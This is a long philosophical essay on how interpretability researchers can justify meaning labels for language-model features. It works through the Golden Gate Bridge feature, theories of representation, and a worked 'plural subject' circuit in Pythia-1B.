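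On this theory, the bridge feature can have content only as part of a larger pattern. For example, it would represent the bridge if its relations to the features for other landmarks matched the positions of those landmarks and the model used these relations.

The main difficulty is that structural matches are easy to find. If three features have increasing average strengths, their order matches three cities from west to east, three kings in order of reign and three mountains in order of height. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the extreme example of a frog's brain in which distances between patterns of activity happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog does not represent the asteroids, because the match does not help explain its success. Most structural theorists therefore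 require that a system exploit the match in a way that helps it succeed at a task.

Søgaard thinks the worry about easy matches is weaker for language models. Researchers compare activations with a measure they fix in advance, usually the angle between directions, so they cannot choose whatever relation fits.

### Role among other states

According to conceptual role semantics, a state's content comes from its place in a network, including what leads to it and what it leads to. The theory suits concepts such as "justice" or "perpetual motion machine", which are meaningful even though nothing in the world clearly corresponds to them. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill (2022) used these examples to argue that a model trained only on text could learn meanings, because the way people use words reveals so much about how concepts are related.

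Suppose a description of a long red bridge in San Francisco activates the bridge feature, which then helps activate features for suspension bridges, fog and California. The bridge feature would have much the same role as a person's concept of the bridge. A feature that represented an instruction to mention the bridge would have a different role, because it would lead mainly to certain words and have little effect on other conclusions. An attribution graph, like the one that leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", partly records such roles.

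The theory has two main problems. The first is that if content depends on the whole network, changing any part of it may change every meaning, so a little extra training could change what the bridge feature means without changing the feature itself. The second is that a role does not determine what would make a thought true. Ned Block's original theory connected the network to the world through perception and action, which a text-only model does not have in any straightforward sense. Millière and Buckner add that it is unclear whether statistical links learned from text are real inferences or only simulate them.

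*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* argues that nothing guarantees that a model's states match reality, because people can freely change the training text and the human ratings. On this view, a model that calls a sentence true is only expressing a commitment within the conversation. If so, we should not expect the bridge feature to stand for a steel structure.

### Do text-trained models represent the world or only text?

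Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment in 2020 to argue for "only text". Two people on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, and eventually answers one of the islanders in the other's place. Its replies about coconuts may be convincing, but it has never encountered a coconut and cannot connect the signal to one. Bender and Koller argue that a language model is in the same position.

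The bridge feature responds to photographs, which give the model a more direct connection to the bridge, but this does not settle what the feature means. On a teleosemantic theory, that depends on whether training selected states for representing the world. Millière and Buckner point out that processing images is then neither necessary nor sufficient for meaning.

#### What training selects for

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that at least some language models represent the world, and fine-tuning is central to their case. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which they prefer, and training adjusts the model toward answers that this network rates highly. If people prefer true answers, truth helps determine which internal states training preserves. According to *Large language models and linguistic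 intentionality* (2024), Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that models may acquire functions concerned with the world from information in a prompt, without changes to their weights. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise argues that training is enough like evolution to satisfy teleosemantics.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion. It argues that the features of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. It says fine-tuning then shifts these features toward representing the human beliefs that people express in texts and in their ratings of answers.

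We can distinguish selection for agreement with raters from selection for truth when the raters are wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937. Suppose nearly all the raters thought it opened in 1936 and preferred answers with that date. Training would strengthen whatever made the model say 1936, so it would have selected for agreement with the raters. When the raters are right, the two kinds of selection have the same effect, and the evidence fits both meanings, as it did for the rabbits that could represent either dogs or things that look like dogs.

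Cojocariu (2026) similarly says in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant draws on the philosophy of scientific models and concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers have defined, not the world directly.

The argument from raters' beliefs is convincing for questions that raters answer from memory. It is weaker if raters check the facts, because their ratings then depend more directly on the world, and weaker still if a program scores the answers. When training rewards code that passes a test, success depends on what the code does and not on what anyone believes about it. Some features of a model might therefore represent facts while others represent beliefs. The ICML paper also argues that understanding does not require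 representing the world. If that is right, a model could understand questions about the bridge even if none of its features represented the bridge.

#### When a structural match is enough

Williams asks the same question of structural theories, using two findings about space and time as a test case. Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Llama 2 and Pythia. They found that an event's position along one direction in activation space tended to lie between those of earlier and later events, and they found similar patterns for locations.

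Williams thinks this is not enough for the models to represent space and time. The match with the world could be a coincidence. It could also be a by-product of a match with the text, because places that are close together may also appear in similar sentences. A structural match supports content about the world only if it meets two conditions:

- Causal sensitivity: the relations between the activations must affect what the model does next.
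- Success relevance: the model's success at its task must depend on how closely these relations match the world.

Some evidence suggests that relations between activations affect what models do. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered a question about Poland's capital by adding a vector to its activation, which changed "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other prompts turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 percent of cases.

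Success relevance is harder to test, because we must first decide what the model's task is. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone knew yet. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would name the wrong capital but correctly predict what people write. Williams uses training history to choose between these tasks. For a model trained only on text, success means predicting likely text. For one fine-tuned on human ratings, it can also mean giving true answers.

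Chen and colleagues extended the space findings by training probes to read the coordinates of cities from two models' activations, then pushing the activations toward or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. This suggests that the match between activations and real coordinates matters to the models' performance. Williams objects that Chen and colleagues should have measured success by how likely the answers were, not by whether they were true, because both models had been trained only on text. Chen and colleagues also did not test any rival structure, such as which words occur together.

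Williams proposes a comparison that would do this, using cases where the facts differ from the most common pairings in text. Australia's capital is Canberra, but "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with its capital, Abuja. A researcher would make two separate edits to the activations, one bringing them closer to the true pairs of countries and capitals, and the other bringing them closer to the pairs that co-occur most. Suppose a model trained only on text gives the actual next token an average probability of 0.60. If the first edit raises this to 0.64 and the second only to 0.61, the model is probably exploiting the match between its activations and the world.

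A model trained only to predict text could pass this test. To imitate a writer who is bad at geography, for instance, it might start from the correct capitals and then add mistakes. The opposite result is equally possible, and Williams concludes that existing experiments do not distinguish between the two.

#### The argument from translation

Søgaard thinks the evidence is already stronger than that. His argument starts from a method for building a bilingual dictionary without any translations. Researchers compute word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) separately from English and German text. One network learns to map the English vectors onto the German ones, while a second is trained to distinguish the mapped vectors from real German ones. When the second network can no longer do this, the mapped vector for "dog" should be close to the vector for "Hund". This works only if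 the two sets of vectors have a similar shape. Li and colleagues found that the representations in vision models and language models are also similar enough to align with very little supervision, although the models had learned from entirely different data.

Søgaard argues that such dictionaries would be impossible if language models learned only how words relate to one another. Since the dictionaries are possible, he concludes that the models have at least weak reference, a reliable mapping to some other representation of the world, such as images or brain recordings. He does not claim that the evidence establishes strong reference, which would be to the world itself.

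The first step is questionable because English and German speakers live in the same world and write about many of the same things. Word statistics in the two languages should therefore have a similar shape, and models that learned only those statistics could still match. The match with vision models is better evidence, because photographs contain no word statistics. But the world could have shaped both the photographs and the text, and the language model might still use only the patterns in the text.

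Landau and Keren likewise argue that alignment between models cannot show why a state represents one thing and not another. They cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models have more chances to align by accident. After Gröger's group controlled for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some of the more local ones remained. Søgaard's reply to the general worry is that models whose structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases also do better on practical tasks. This is evidence that the structure matters, but it lacks the comparison with a rival structure that Williams asks for.

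Søgaard also gives a role to history outside the model. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to a thing because a chain of speakers connects each use of the name to the occasion when someone first gave the thing that name. Søgaard suggests that structure may fix what colour words mean, while such chains fix what proper names refer to. "Golden Gate Bridge" is a proper name, so the model may be connected to the bridge itself through the history of the name in its training text.

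However, that history cannot determine what an individual feature represents. Søgaard imagines two models that start from different random weights and learn from the same sentence, "Benny slams the door". One learns to predict "door" from "slams", while the other wrongly learns to predict it from "Benny". The words have the same history in both models, but the features that predict "door" respond to different words.

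### Whether features have meanings one by one

So far we have treated the bridge feature as if it could have a meaning by itself. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether this is right, though his main subject is word meaning. Language models represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. He has argued that this suggests holism, the view that words get their meaning from their relations to other words. On this view, two models with different numbers of dimensions could capture the same meaning for a word by giving it the same neighbours.

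Alternatively, the meaning of "king" might be a combination of SAE features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", since an SAE rebuilds each activation by adding features together. Grindrod argues that rebuilding an activation this way does not show that the features are parts of the word's meaning. Similarly, if we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could rebuild many different words using some of the same columns, but this would not show that the columns were parts of the words' meanings.

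He then looks at real features. In an early dictionary for a very small model, the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick* noticeably activated only four features. One responded to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that predict "me" or "myself", and one apparently to verbs about parts of the body. The "grow" feature supplies nearly all the word's meaning, and the others mostly describe how the sentence uses it. A random sample of 25 features from Gemma 2 2B included features for references to salt, air conditioning systems and sports injuries, which are too specific to be the basic parts of other meanings. He finds little improvement in a newer kind of dictionary that trains some features to be more general.

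Grindrod therefore suggests that features belong in the same network as words, and that their meanings depend on their neighbours in it. He contrasts this with atomism, the view that each item has its meaning independently of the rest. Standard practice resembles atomism, because researchers label the features in a dictionary one at a time and record little about how they are related.

Grindrod's proposal works only if features can be counted. But between any two directions there is a third, so the space contains infinitely many directions, which could not form a network of separate items. Grindrod replies that most of these directions mean nothing, since we would not expect to find a meaningful feature exactly halfway between salt and air conditioning. This is plausible, but it rests on intuitions about meaning rather than on a test of which directions the model uses.

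Holism matters most when researchers compare models. Suppose two models each have a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature's nearest neighbours are features for other San Francisco landmarks in one model and for suspension bridges in the other. An atomist could give both features the same label. A holist would say that their meanings differ to some extent, and could measure the difference by counting shared neighbours. Including a feature's neighbours in its label would be useful on either view, because it would help to distinguish the 101 features labelled "plural nouns".

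### How to choose between rival contents

Many disputes about content do not require a theory of content, because the rivals make different predictions:

1. Write down the rival contents, including at least one about text and one about the model's output.
2. For each pair, find an input or an edit for which they predict different activity or different effects.
3. Record the predictions before running the experiment.
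4. Test weak activity as well as strong, and effects as well as activity.

Researchers have tested directions that seemed to represent whether a statement is true. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which Levinstein and Herrmann used popular methods to train probes to separate true statements from false ones, then tested them on the negations of the same statements. If the probes had detected truth, they should have worked on the negations too. They did worse than chance, as one might expect if they had detected something like "sounds like a simple sentence from Wikipedia".

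Comparing turns can show whether a direction in Othello-GPT means "black" or "mine", which edits could not do. Only a direction for "mine" should switch colors when the other player is about to move.

These are possible tests for the bridge feature:

| Rivals | Test | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge, or the phrase | A story about a café named "The Golden Gate Bridge" | The activity should be strong throughout if the feature represents the phrase, and should fade once the story makes clear that it is about a café if it represents the bridge |
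| The bridge, or an instruction to mention it | Suppress the feature while the model answers questions about the bridge's colour and age | The answers should get worse if it represents the bridge, and change little if it is an instruction |
| The bridge, or San Francisco landmarks in general | Suppress its weak activity while the model answers questions about another landmark | The answers should get worse if it represents landmarks in general, and stay the same or improve if the activity is an error |
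| The bridge, or input about the bridge | None known | The model receives nothing except input, so both predict the same activity |

A single result may not be decisive. For example, the model may have other ways of answering a question about the bridge's colour, so an unchanged answer would be only weak evidence for the instruction.

Sometimes no known test separates two possible meanings of a feature. Researchers may not have thought of the right input, so it helps to report which inputs they have tried. The model may also be unable to distinguish the two things. Similarly, people once called both jadeite and nephrite "jade" because they could not tell the minerals apart. If a model treats two things alike in every context, the safest label covers both.

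In other cases, only a theory of content can distinguish the rival meanings. "The bridge" and "input about the bridge" predict the same activity and the same effects, but a teleosemanticist could still choose between them by looking at how the model was trained. A researcher who prefers one should say which theory the choice depends on, or use a label that leaves the question open. Choosing one because it is simpler would require an argument that simplicity is relevant to what a feature means.

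## What a posited meaning must explain

A label can fit its feature, name something the model uses and beat every rival that anyone has tested, and still add nothing to our understanding of the model. Suppose someone calls a direction in activation space "plural subject". A sceptic could reply that a list of the tokens that activate it, and of the verbs it promotes, already covers everything we know. The explanatory-power criterion sets out what would answer the sceptic. An interpreter may attribute a content to a feature only if the model's behaviour shows a pattern that meets three conditions:

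1. The pattern follows from the causal facts about the feature together with the claim that the feature represents this content.
2. The causal facts alone do not yield the pattern, or yield it only one case at a time.
3. Part of the pattern no longer follows if we replace the content with a rival.

If two contents meet the first two conditions and nothing separates them, the evidence supports only what they have in common.

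### What a complete causal description leaves out

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can calculate its output for any prompt exactly. The calculation consists of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, none of which refers to plurals or bridges. Attributing content to the model's features therefore cannot improve the prediction of a single output. If explaining an output meant only deriving it, no label would meet the criterion.

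In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers have this complete description and still do not understand the models. They compare this to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe but might still not know the regularities in how the particles behave. We could describe a pendulum by listing its position at every moment, but an equation and a starting point replace the whole list and also cover moments that nobody recorded. They add that compression alone is not enough, because a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

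The philosopher Cameron Yetman makes a similar point in *Representation in large language models* with an example from Nicholas Shea. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder under many conditions, and physical accounts of any two trips may have little in common. If the squirrel represents where the feeder is and has the goal of reaching it, one explanation covers all the trips. Yetman adds that covering many cases isn't enough, since "what happens, happens" covers every case but is uninformative.

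A language model computes two long and different lists of numbers for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The parents near the car", but both lead to a high probability for "are". A meaning attributed to the model's internal features must explain what the two cases share and what the model will do with "The violins in the shop", because the lists alone don't show either.

We could also describe the feature much more briefly, without attributing content to it, by saying that it is active after certain nouns and raises the probability of certain verbs. This description covers many cases at once, so it is harder to improve on by positing a meaning.

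### Representations and relays

In *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey (2007) argued that many theories of the brain call things representations without good reason. As a graduate student in the 1980s, he kept asking how the parts of a neural network functioned as representations, and people often shrugged and asked what else the parts could be doing. His "job description challenge" requires anyone who posits a representation to explain how a physical state serves as one in the system. Ward (2026) stresses that this differs from asking what the state represents, which already assumes that it represents something.

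Ramsey thinks that states that merely respond to a stimulus and then affect other states do not meet the challenge. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* lists some of these "receptors": edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in frogs and the mechanism by which a Venus flytrap detects prey. Ramsey prefers to call such states relays. According to Sprevak's review of Ramsey's book, the argument is that psychologists could use that term instead and carry on much as before, so calling the states representations had explained nothing.

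Most labelled features look like receptors. A default label describes what activates the feature, and a list of top logits shows which tokens the feature promotes. A label such as "a relay from plural nouns to plural verbs" describes both.

Ramsey accepts two kinds of state as representations. The first kind are elements of an internal model or simulation, each standing for part of the thing modelled. The second are the inputs and outputs of a smaller computation inside a larger one. He found both in classical theories, which treat the mind as a processor of symbols, and thought neural networks generally had neither.

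He was not writing about language models, but his standard is useful here too. Othello-GPT's directions for the squares plausibly count as representations, because together they correspond to the layout of the board and the model uses them to find legal moves. The case for "plural subject" would be stronger if the model combined the feature's value with other values in a computation. For example, plural and present might give "are", while plural and past gave "were". Ward's proposal for states that direct behaviour supports a similar requirement, since it counts them as representations only if they can be separated from particular behaviours. A feature that only raised the probability of "are" would fail that test.

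### Explaining success and failure

In Shea's own account, from his 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science*, content instead explains why a system succeeds or fails at a task. The system must exploit some relation between its internal states and the world, such as a correlation or a structural match, and it must perform the task reliably because of evolution, learning or a similar process. For example, the accuracy of their maps can explain why one traveller arrives and another gets lost. We could describe both journeys as chains of causes, but that description alone would give us no reason to call one of them a failure.

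To justify a label on this account, researchers would have to show that the model's success depends on whether the feature is right. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 sentences, the feature matches the subject's grammatical number in 950. The model picks the correct verb in 940 of those 950 sentences but in only 5 of the other 50, so 45 of its 55 errors occur where the feature is wrong. If correcting the feature also corrected the verb in most of those 45 sentences, "plural subject" would explain something that a list of causes does not.

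Yetman thinks tying representation to success is too strict. A person who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but it is still a map. He therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that persists under small changes in conditions.

This issue arises in a real model. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found five neurons in Pythia-1B that respond to whether the subject is singular or plural and push the model toward the wrong verb. Replacing their activity with its average increased the model's preference for the right verb by about 25 percent. These neurons carry the information and have a robust effect, so Yetman could say that they represent grammatical number. On Shea's account, they do so only if they contribute to some success, perhaps by keeping the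 model from being overconfident.

### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Frances Egan denies that content of this kind is part of the explanation. On her account, a computational theory specifies the mathematical function that a system computes, the steps of the computation and the structures that carry them out. It also includes facts about the environment, such as which external properties reliably occur with which internal states. She thinks this is enough to explain why the system succeeds. She calls the added claim that a state represents an edge or a fly a "gloss", an informal description that serves some purpose.

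In her example, the same state in a frog's brain correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. A theorist interested in the frog's place in its environment may say that the state means "fly". One who studies its survival may prefer "food", and one who studies how the mechanism works may prefer "small dark moving thing". Such a gloss is useful because it lets us sort the frog's responses into accurate ones and mistakes, but facts about the frog don't determine which gloss is right.

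A commenter objected that theorists are already interpreting the frog when they decide to study "prey-catching". Egan replied that a theory can leave meaning out of its explanation even when we describe what it explains in terms of meaning.

On a strict reading of the criterion, Egan's view would rule out every label, because correlations and computations would explain everything that contents seem to explain. But her theory without content includes the fact that the feature occurs with plural subjects, and that fact, unlike a list of tokens, supports nearly all the predictions that the label does. So the dispute makes little difference to whether an interpreter may mention plural subjects. It matters more when two labels agree about both the causes and the effects of a feature. For example, a linguist might label a feature "plural subject" and an engineer might label it "calls for a plural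 verb". Egan would ask each only for the causal account and a purpose that the wording serves.

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, agrees with Egan on what would make content explanatory. Scientists would have to distinguish the system's states partly by their content, and a natural relation, rather than an audience's needs, would have to determine that content. He argues that Chang and Tsao's 2017 study of face recognition meets both conditions. He also proposes the useful test that a change in content must change what the system does or how it does it.

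By this test, "plural subject" and "plural nearest noun" differ in more than wording, because if the feature came to track the nearest noun, the model would start writing "The key to the cabinets are".

Egan combines this view of content with realism about vehicles. Mace and Roskies call this pairing uneasy in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*. The pairing is even harder to maintain for SAE features, because the size of the dictionary affects which vehicles researchers find.

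### Yetman's case for representations in language models

Yetman thinks that representations explain some of what language models do. He considers the alternative that a model works like a look-up table, which stores each input with its output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no answer for 13 × 12, and a model that only retrieved stored patterns should likewise fail on unfamiliar input.

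Othello-GPT did not fail when researchers left a quarter of the possible games out of its training data. Yetman's other example is a study by Patel and Pavlick, who gave a GPT model 60 pairs of colour codes and names from one part of the spectrum and asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time. Because the model might have memorised such pairs in training, Patel and Pavlick also rotated the colour space, which gave every code a new name but kept the relations between colours. The figure was then 36 percent, compared with 13 percent when they shuffled the pairs at random. In an earlier version of *Representation in large language models*, Yetman calls representations the key to explaining performance that is "robust, systematic, and flexible".

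He does not think that such performance proves anything by itself. Suppose Maha has to collect her children from school on an unfamiliar route. She may have a map, but she could also try every road, or follow a rule such as "take every second right turn" that happens to work in her city. And if she never arrives, she may still have had a good map and met a closed road. Yetman therefore gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent a property:

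- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Exploitability: the system can use this information.
- Behaviour: using it enables robust behaviour related to the property.
- Role: the state is part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Without the last condition, almost anything would count as representing almost anything else. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink its printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent that ink, because nobody uses the information to find a route.

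Researchers can test the first two conditions with simple probes and the other two with edits, much as in Harding's tests. If an edit changes nothing, the state may still have a role, because another cause could be enough to produce the same effect. Researchers should therefore also remove the possible causes together.

Yetman concludes that Othello-GPT has representations and that the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also appear to meet all four conditions. The conclusion about Othello-GPT is much better supported, because Anthropic's steering experiment did not test the bridge feature at its ordinary strength.

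The four conditions are also too permissive to determine which label a feature should get. To the objection that a probe for one property may have found another that correlates with it, Yetman replies that the state still carries information about the first. That is true, but it leaves "plural noun" and "plural subject" as equally acceptable labels for many features.

### Duede's doubt about single units

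Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, warns against inferring that a network's parts represent something because the whole network does. He accepts that a trained network represents its target, since its inputs and outputs correspond to things we can identify. But scientific models differ in how far we can interpret their individual parts. In a simple regression, nearly every variable stands for something measured, such as height. By contrast, physicists have simulated fluids with points that hop around a two-dimensional grid in discrete steps. The overall flow is realistic, but anyone who took the grid to be part of the fluid would draw false conclusions about real water.

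Duede thinks we should group deep learning models with the grid. The evidence does not justify a general belief that units, layers or weights stand for individual aspects of the target.

The results from Pythia-1B give him some support. After 2,000 training steps, the model already chose the right verb as well as it ever would, but it took roughly 555 neurons at the subject's position to account for half the effect on the verb. By the end of training it took about 31. Good performance is therefore poor evidence that a few units carry the property.

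But Duede's argument is about what to assume before examining a unit, and examination does support giving some units a meaning. Yao and colleagues identified ten neurons that are strongly active on plural nouns and nearly inactive otherwise. One of them averaged 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11on words that are not nouns. "Responds to plural nouns" is a well-supported description of each neuron, though none of them is *the* representation of plurality, since they represent it together.

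### Conditions and virtues of mechanistic explanations

Two groups of researchers studied the same model on the same algorithmic task and proposed explanations that both looked valid but described incompatible mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this case in *Evaluating Explanations* to argue that the field needs agreed standards for choosing between explanations.

They start from four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic:

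- Model-level: it concerns the network itself, rather than the prompting, sampling or tools around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- Falsifiable: it makes predictions that a test could contradict.

A label alone cannot meet these conditions, because it names one step of the explanation and leaves the rest to be worked out. "The feature is there to make verbs agree" does not meet them either, because it gives a purpose instead of a mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want each step of the explanation to match what happens inside the model, so an explanation that only reproduces the model's outputs is not enough.

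Explanations that qualify can still be better or worse. Among the virtues that Ayonrinde and Jaburi list are accuracy, which is the probability of the known data $x$ given the explanation $E$, and fruitfulness, which is the same probability for data that nobody had when the explanation was made. They also value co-explanation, the extent to which an explanation ties separate observations together:

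$$\text{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

For example, suppose we know that a model has been given a subject but not whether the subject was plural. There is a one-half chance that it ranks "are" above "is", and the same chance that it ranks "have" above "has". If one feature for grammatical number controls both rankings, the chance of getting both plural forms is also one half, and the co-explanation is $\log_2(0.5/0.25) = 1$ bit. If two unrelated mechanisms control them, the chance is one quarter and the co-explanation is zero.

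Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that every common method falls short of these standards in some way. Clustering similar inputs gives no causal mechanism. SAE features may be active without affecting the output much, which leaves an interpreter free to say almost anything about them. Work on circuits, the parts of a network that together carry out a task, explains causes better but usually treats each task separately. They rate compact proofs highest, which turn an explanation into a mathematical guarantee about a model's performance, but nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger models.

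They give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being "hard to vary" when choosing between valid explanations. An explanation is hard to vary if it cannot easily be adjusted to fit results that contradict it.

### A worked example: "plural subject"

In English the verb agrees with its subject even when another noun is closer, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Yao and colleagues tested Pythia-1B on 192 pairs of sentence openings. The two openings in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and the model passed if it gave the right verb a higher probability than the wrong one in both. It passed on 94.8 percent of the pairs.

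Researchers have looked in more than one model for the vehicle that carries the subject's number. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports SAE features in Pythia-70M that detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. Fewer than 100 features and SAE error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas accounting for half of it took about 1,500 neurons. In Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues reduced the main route to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons respond to plural nouns at the subject position, the head carries the number to the position where the model predicts the verb, and the other eight neurons adjust the probabilities of verb forms. A single direction within the head has about the same effect on the verb as the whole head.

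That direction is the best candidate for the label "plural subject". The ten neurons can't be given that label yet, because Yao and colleagues measured them on single words after "The", where a plural noun and a plural subject look the same. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check the neurons on "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets", where the noun is plural but isn't the subject.

These are some of the label's rivals:

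| Label | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Plural subject | The verb changes with the number of the subject and ignores the second noun |
| Plural nearest noun | The model gets one sentence wrong in every pair, because the second noun is the same in both |
| A list of the plural nouns tested so far | None for other nouns |
| Say "are" | The feature promotes "are" but not "were" or "have" |

If the nearest noun controlled the verb, the model would have scored 0 percent. To find out whether the 18 neurons and the head carry the subject's number, Yao and colleagues gave them the activations from the other sentence in the pair. They measured the result by the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. Before the swap this was 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable. A complete reversal would have brought it to −3.48, and the swap brought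 it to −2.29, so it went

$$\frac{3.48-(-2.29)}{3.48-(-3.48)} = 83\%$$

of the way. Swapping only the single direction in the head went 71 percent of the way.

They also took activations from randomly chosen sentences whose subject had the opposite number and whose second noun could be singular or plural. Swapping the whole circuit still went 84 percent of the way, which favours "subject" over "nearest noun". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* builds this comparison into its design, using 32,000 prompts made from ten templates, 40 subject words and 20 distracting nouns. One edit uses activations from a prompt with a different subject number, which should change the verb. The control changes the number of the distracting noun, which should leave the verb the same. The paper chooses features using one set of words and templates and tests them on another.

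The mistakes that remained at the end of training came in sentences where the second noun differed in number from the subject. Yao and colleagues suggest that the second noun attracts the verb, as it sometimes does in people's speech. If the direction represents the subject's number, we can ask where such a mistake happens. In "The key to the cabinets are", the direction may wrongly indicate a plural subject, in which case setting it to its usual singular value should restore "is". If it already indicates a singular subject, the model represented the subject's number correctly and went wrong elsewhere, perhaps through a weaker head that also carries number. A list of tokens and effects alone would give us no reason to distinguish these two kinds of mistake.

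**Generalisation.** Yao and colleagues found the circuit using a vocabulary of 16 nouns. The swap went 82 percent of the way with 13 new subjects and 85 percent with 36 new pairs of verb forms. It also worked across two kinds of relative clause (89 and 80 percent) and in sentences from Wikipedia (82 percent). We would expect all five results if the label is "plural subject". If the label were only a list of the original nouns, we would not expect the swap to work with new ones, and without any label we would have nothing to connect the results.

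From the label, we also expected the swap to work fully when an adverb followed the second noun, as in "The keys to the cabinet probably", but it went only 42 percent of the way. The model still preferred the right verb as strongly as before, so other components must have been contributing. Yao and colleagues suspect that the neurons that adjust the verb work mainly when the verb comes straight after a noun phrase. "Plural subject" can still describe what the circuit carries, but the claim that this circuit controls agreement needs a limit.

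### Explanations made up after the fact

This criterion may seem too easy to meet, because an inventive person can always find something for a posited meaning to explain. Take a feature labeled "more than one thing", which fits "keys", "parents" and "violins". Suppose the feature is also active on "scissors", which names one object but takes a plural verb, and inactive on "furniture", which usually names several objects but takes a singular verb. A defender could make the label fit every result by saying that scissors have two blades and that we think of furniture as a single mass.

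The best reply is to test the label on cases that weren't used to shape it. The amended label still handles "tweezers" and "luggage", but it fails on "outskirts", which takes a plural verb without being several things or having two matching parts. The defender can keep adding exceptions, first for "outskirts" and then for "thanks", until the label is little more than a list of words, whereas "plural subject" handles all four words without amendment.

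Ayonrinde and Jaburi's virtues put numbers on the difference. For them, an explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

$$\log P(x \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. No small change to it then improves the fit by more than it adds in complexity. Fruitfulness penalises the list more directly. Suppose we test eight new nouns, and "plural subject" gave each of the observed results a probability of 0.9. A list of old nouns is no help with new ones, so it gives each result 0.5. The fruitfulness of the label is $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ and that of the list is $0.5^8 \approx 0.004$, a ratio of about 110 to 1.

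Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people's professions from texts in which gender predicted profession perfectly, so that it could rely on either. A person then inspected the features it used and removed those that seemed irrelevant to the task, without needing data in which gender did not predict profession. On balanced data, where gender did not predict profession, the removal raised the classifier's accuracy from 61.9 to 88.5 percent and reduced the share of its answers that matched gender from 87.4 to 54 percent. The person's judgments about what the features meant had correctly predicted how the classifier would behave on a new kind of data. The result supports those judgments as a group but does not show that each was correct.

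New cases can also distinguish between labels that seem equivalent. "Plural subject" and "subject that takes a plural verb" apply to the same subjects in nearly every sentence of American English. But British writers often write "The team are", with a plural verb after a noun that is singular in form. If the feature is active on "team" in British texts and inactive in American ones, the second label is better. If it is inactive in both and the model still writes "are" in British texts, the first label is better, and some other part of the model must be producing the plural verb.

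## Measuring the simplicity of an interpretation

The test for a hard-to-vary explanation subtracts its complexity from the logarithm of its accuracy. To apply it to the label "plural subject", we would need to measure the label's complexity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three ways to do so. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation posits. Conciseness is the number of bits needed to state the explanation. Complexity, in a narrower sense, is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the explanation. They note that these measures may rank explanations differently, and that counting things is hard because it is often unclear what counts as one thing.

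An interpretation's simplicity also depends on whether we measure the label, the dictionary that the feature belongs to, or the map from activations to labels, such as a probe. Making one of these simpler can make another more complex.

### The length of a label

Suppose we want to tell a colleague which of 1,000 texts activate a feature. She has the texts but not the model, so we send her a label as our hypothesis and then correct its mistakes. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes the length of such a message as

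$$|H| + |D:H|$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and $|D:H|$ is the number needed to state the data once the hypothesis is known. This sum is the two-part description length. The minimum description length principle is to choose the hypothesis that makes it smallest.

In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 texts activate the feature, and there are two candidate labels:

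| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits needed to state the label | 20 | 35 |
| Texts the label covers | 200 | 110 |
| Active texts among those | 100 | 95 |
| Active texts the label misses | 0 | 5 |

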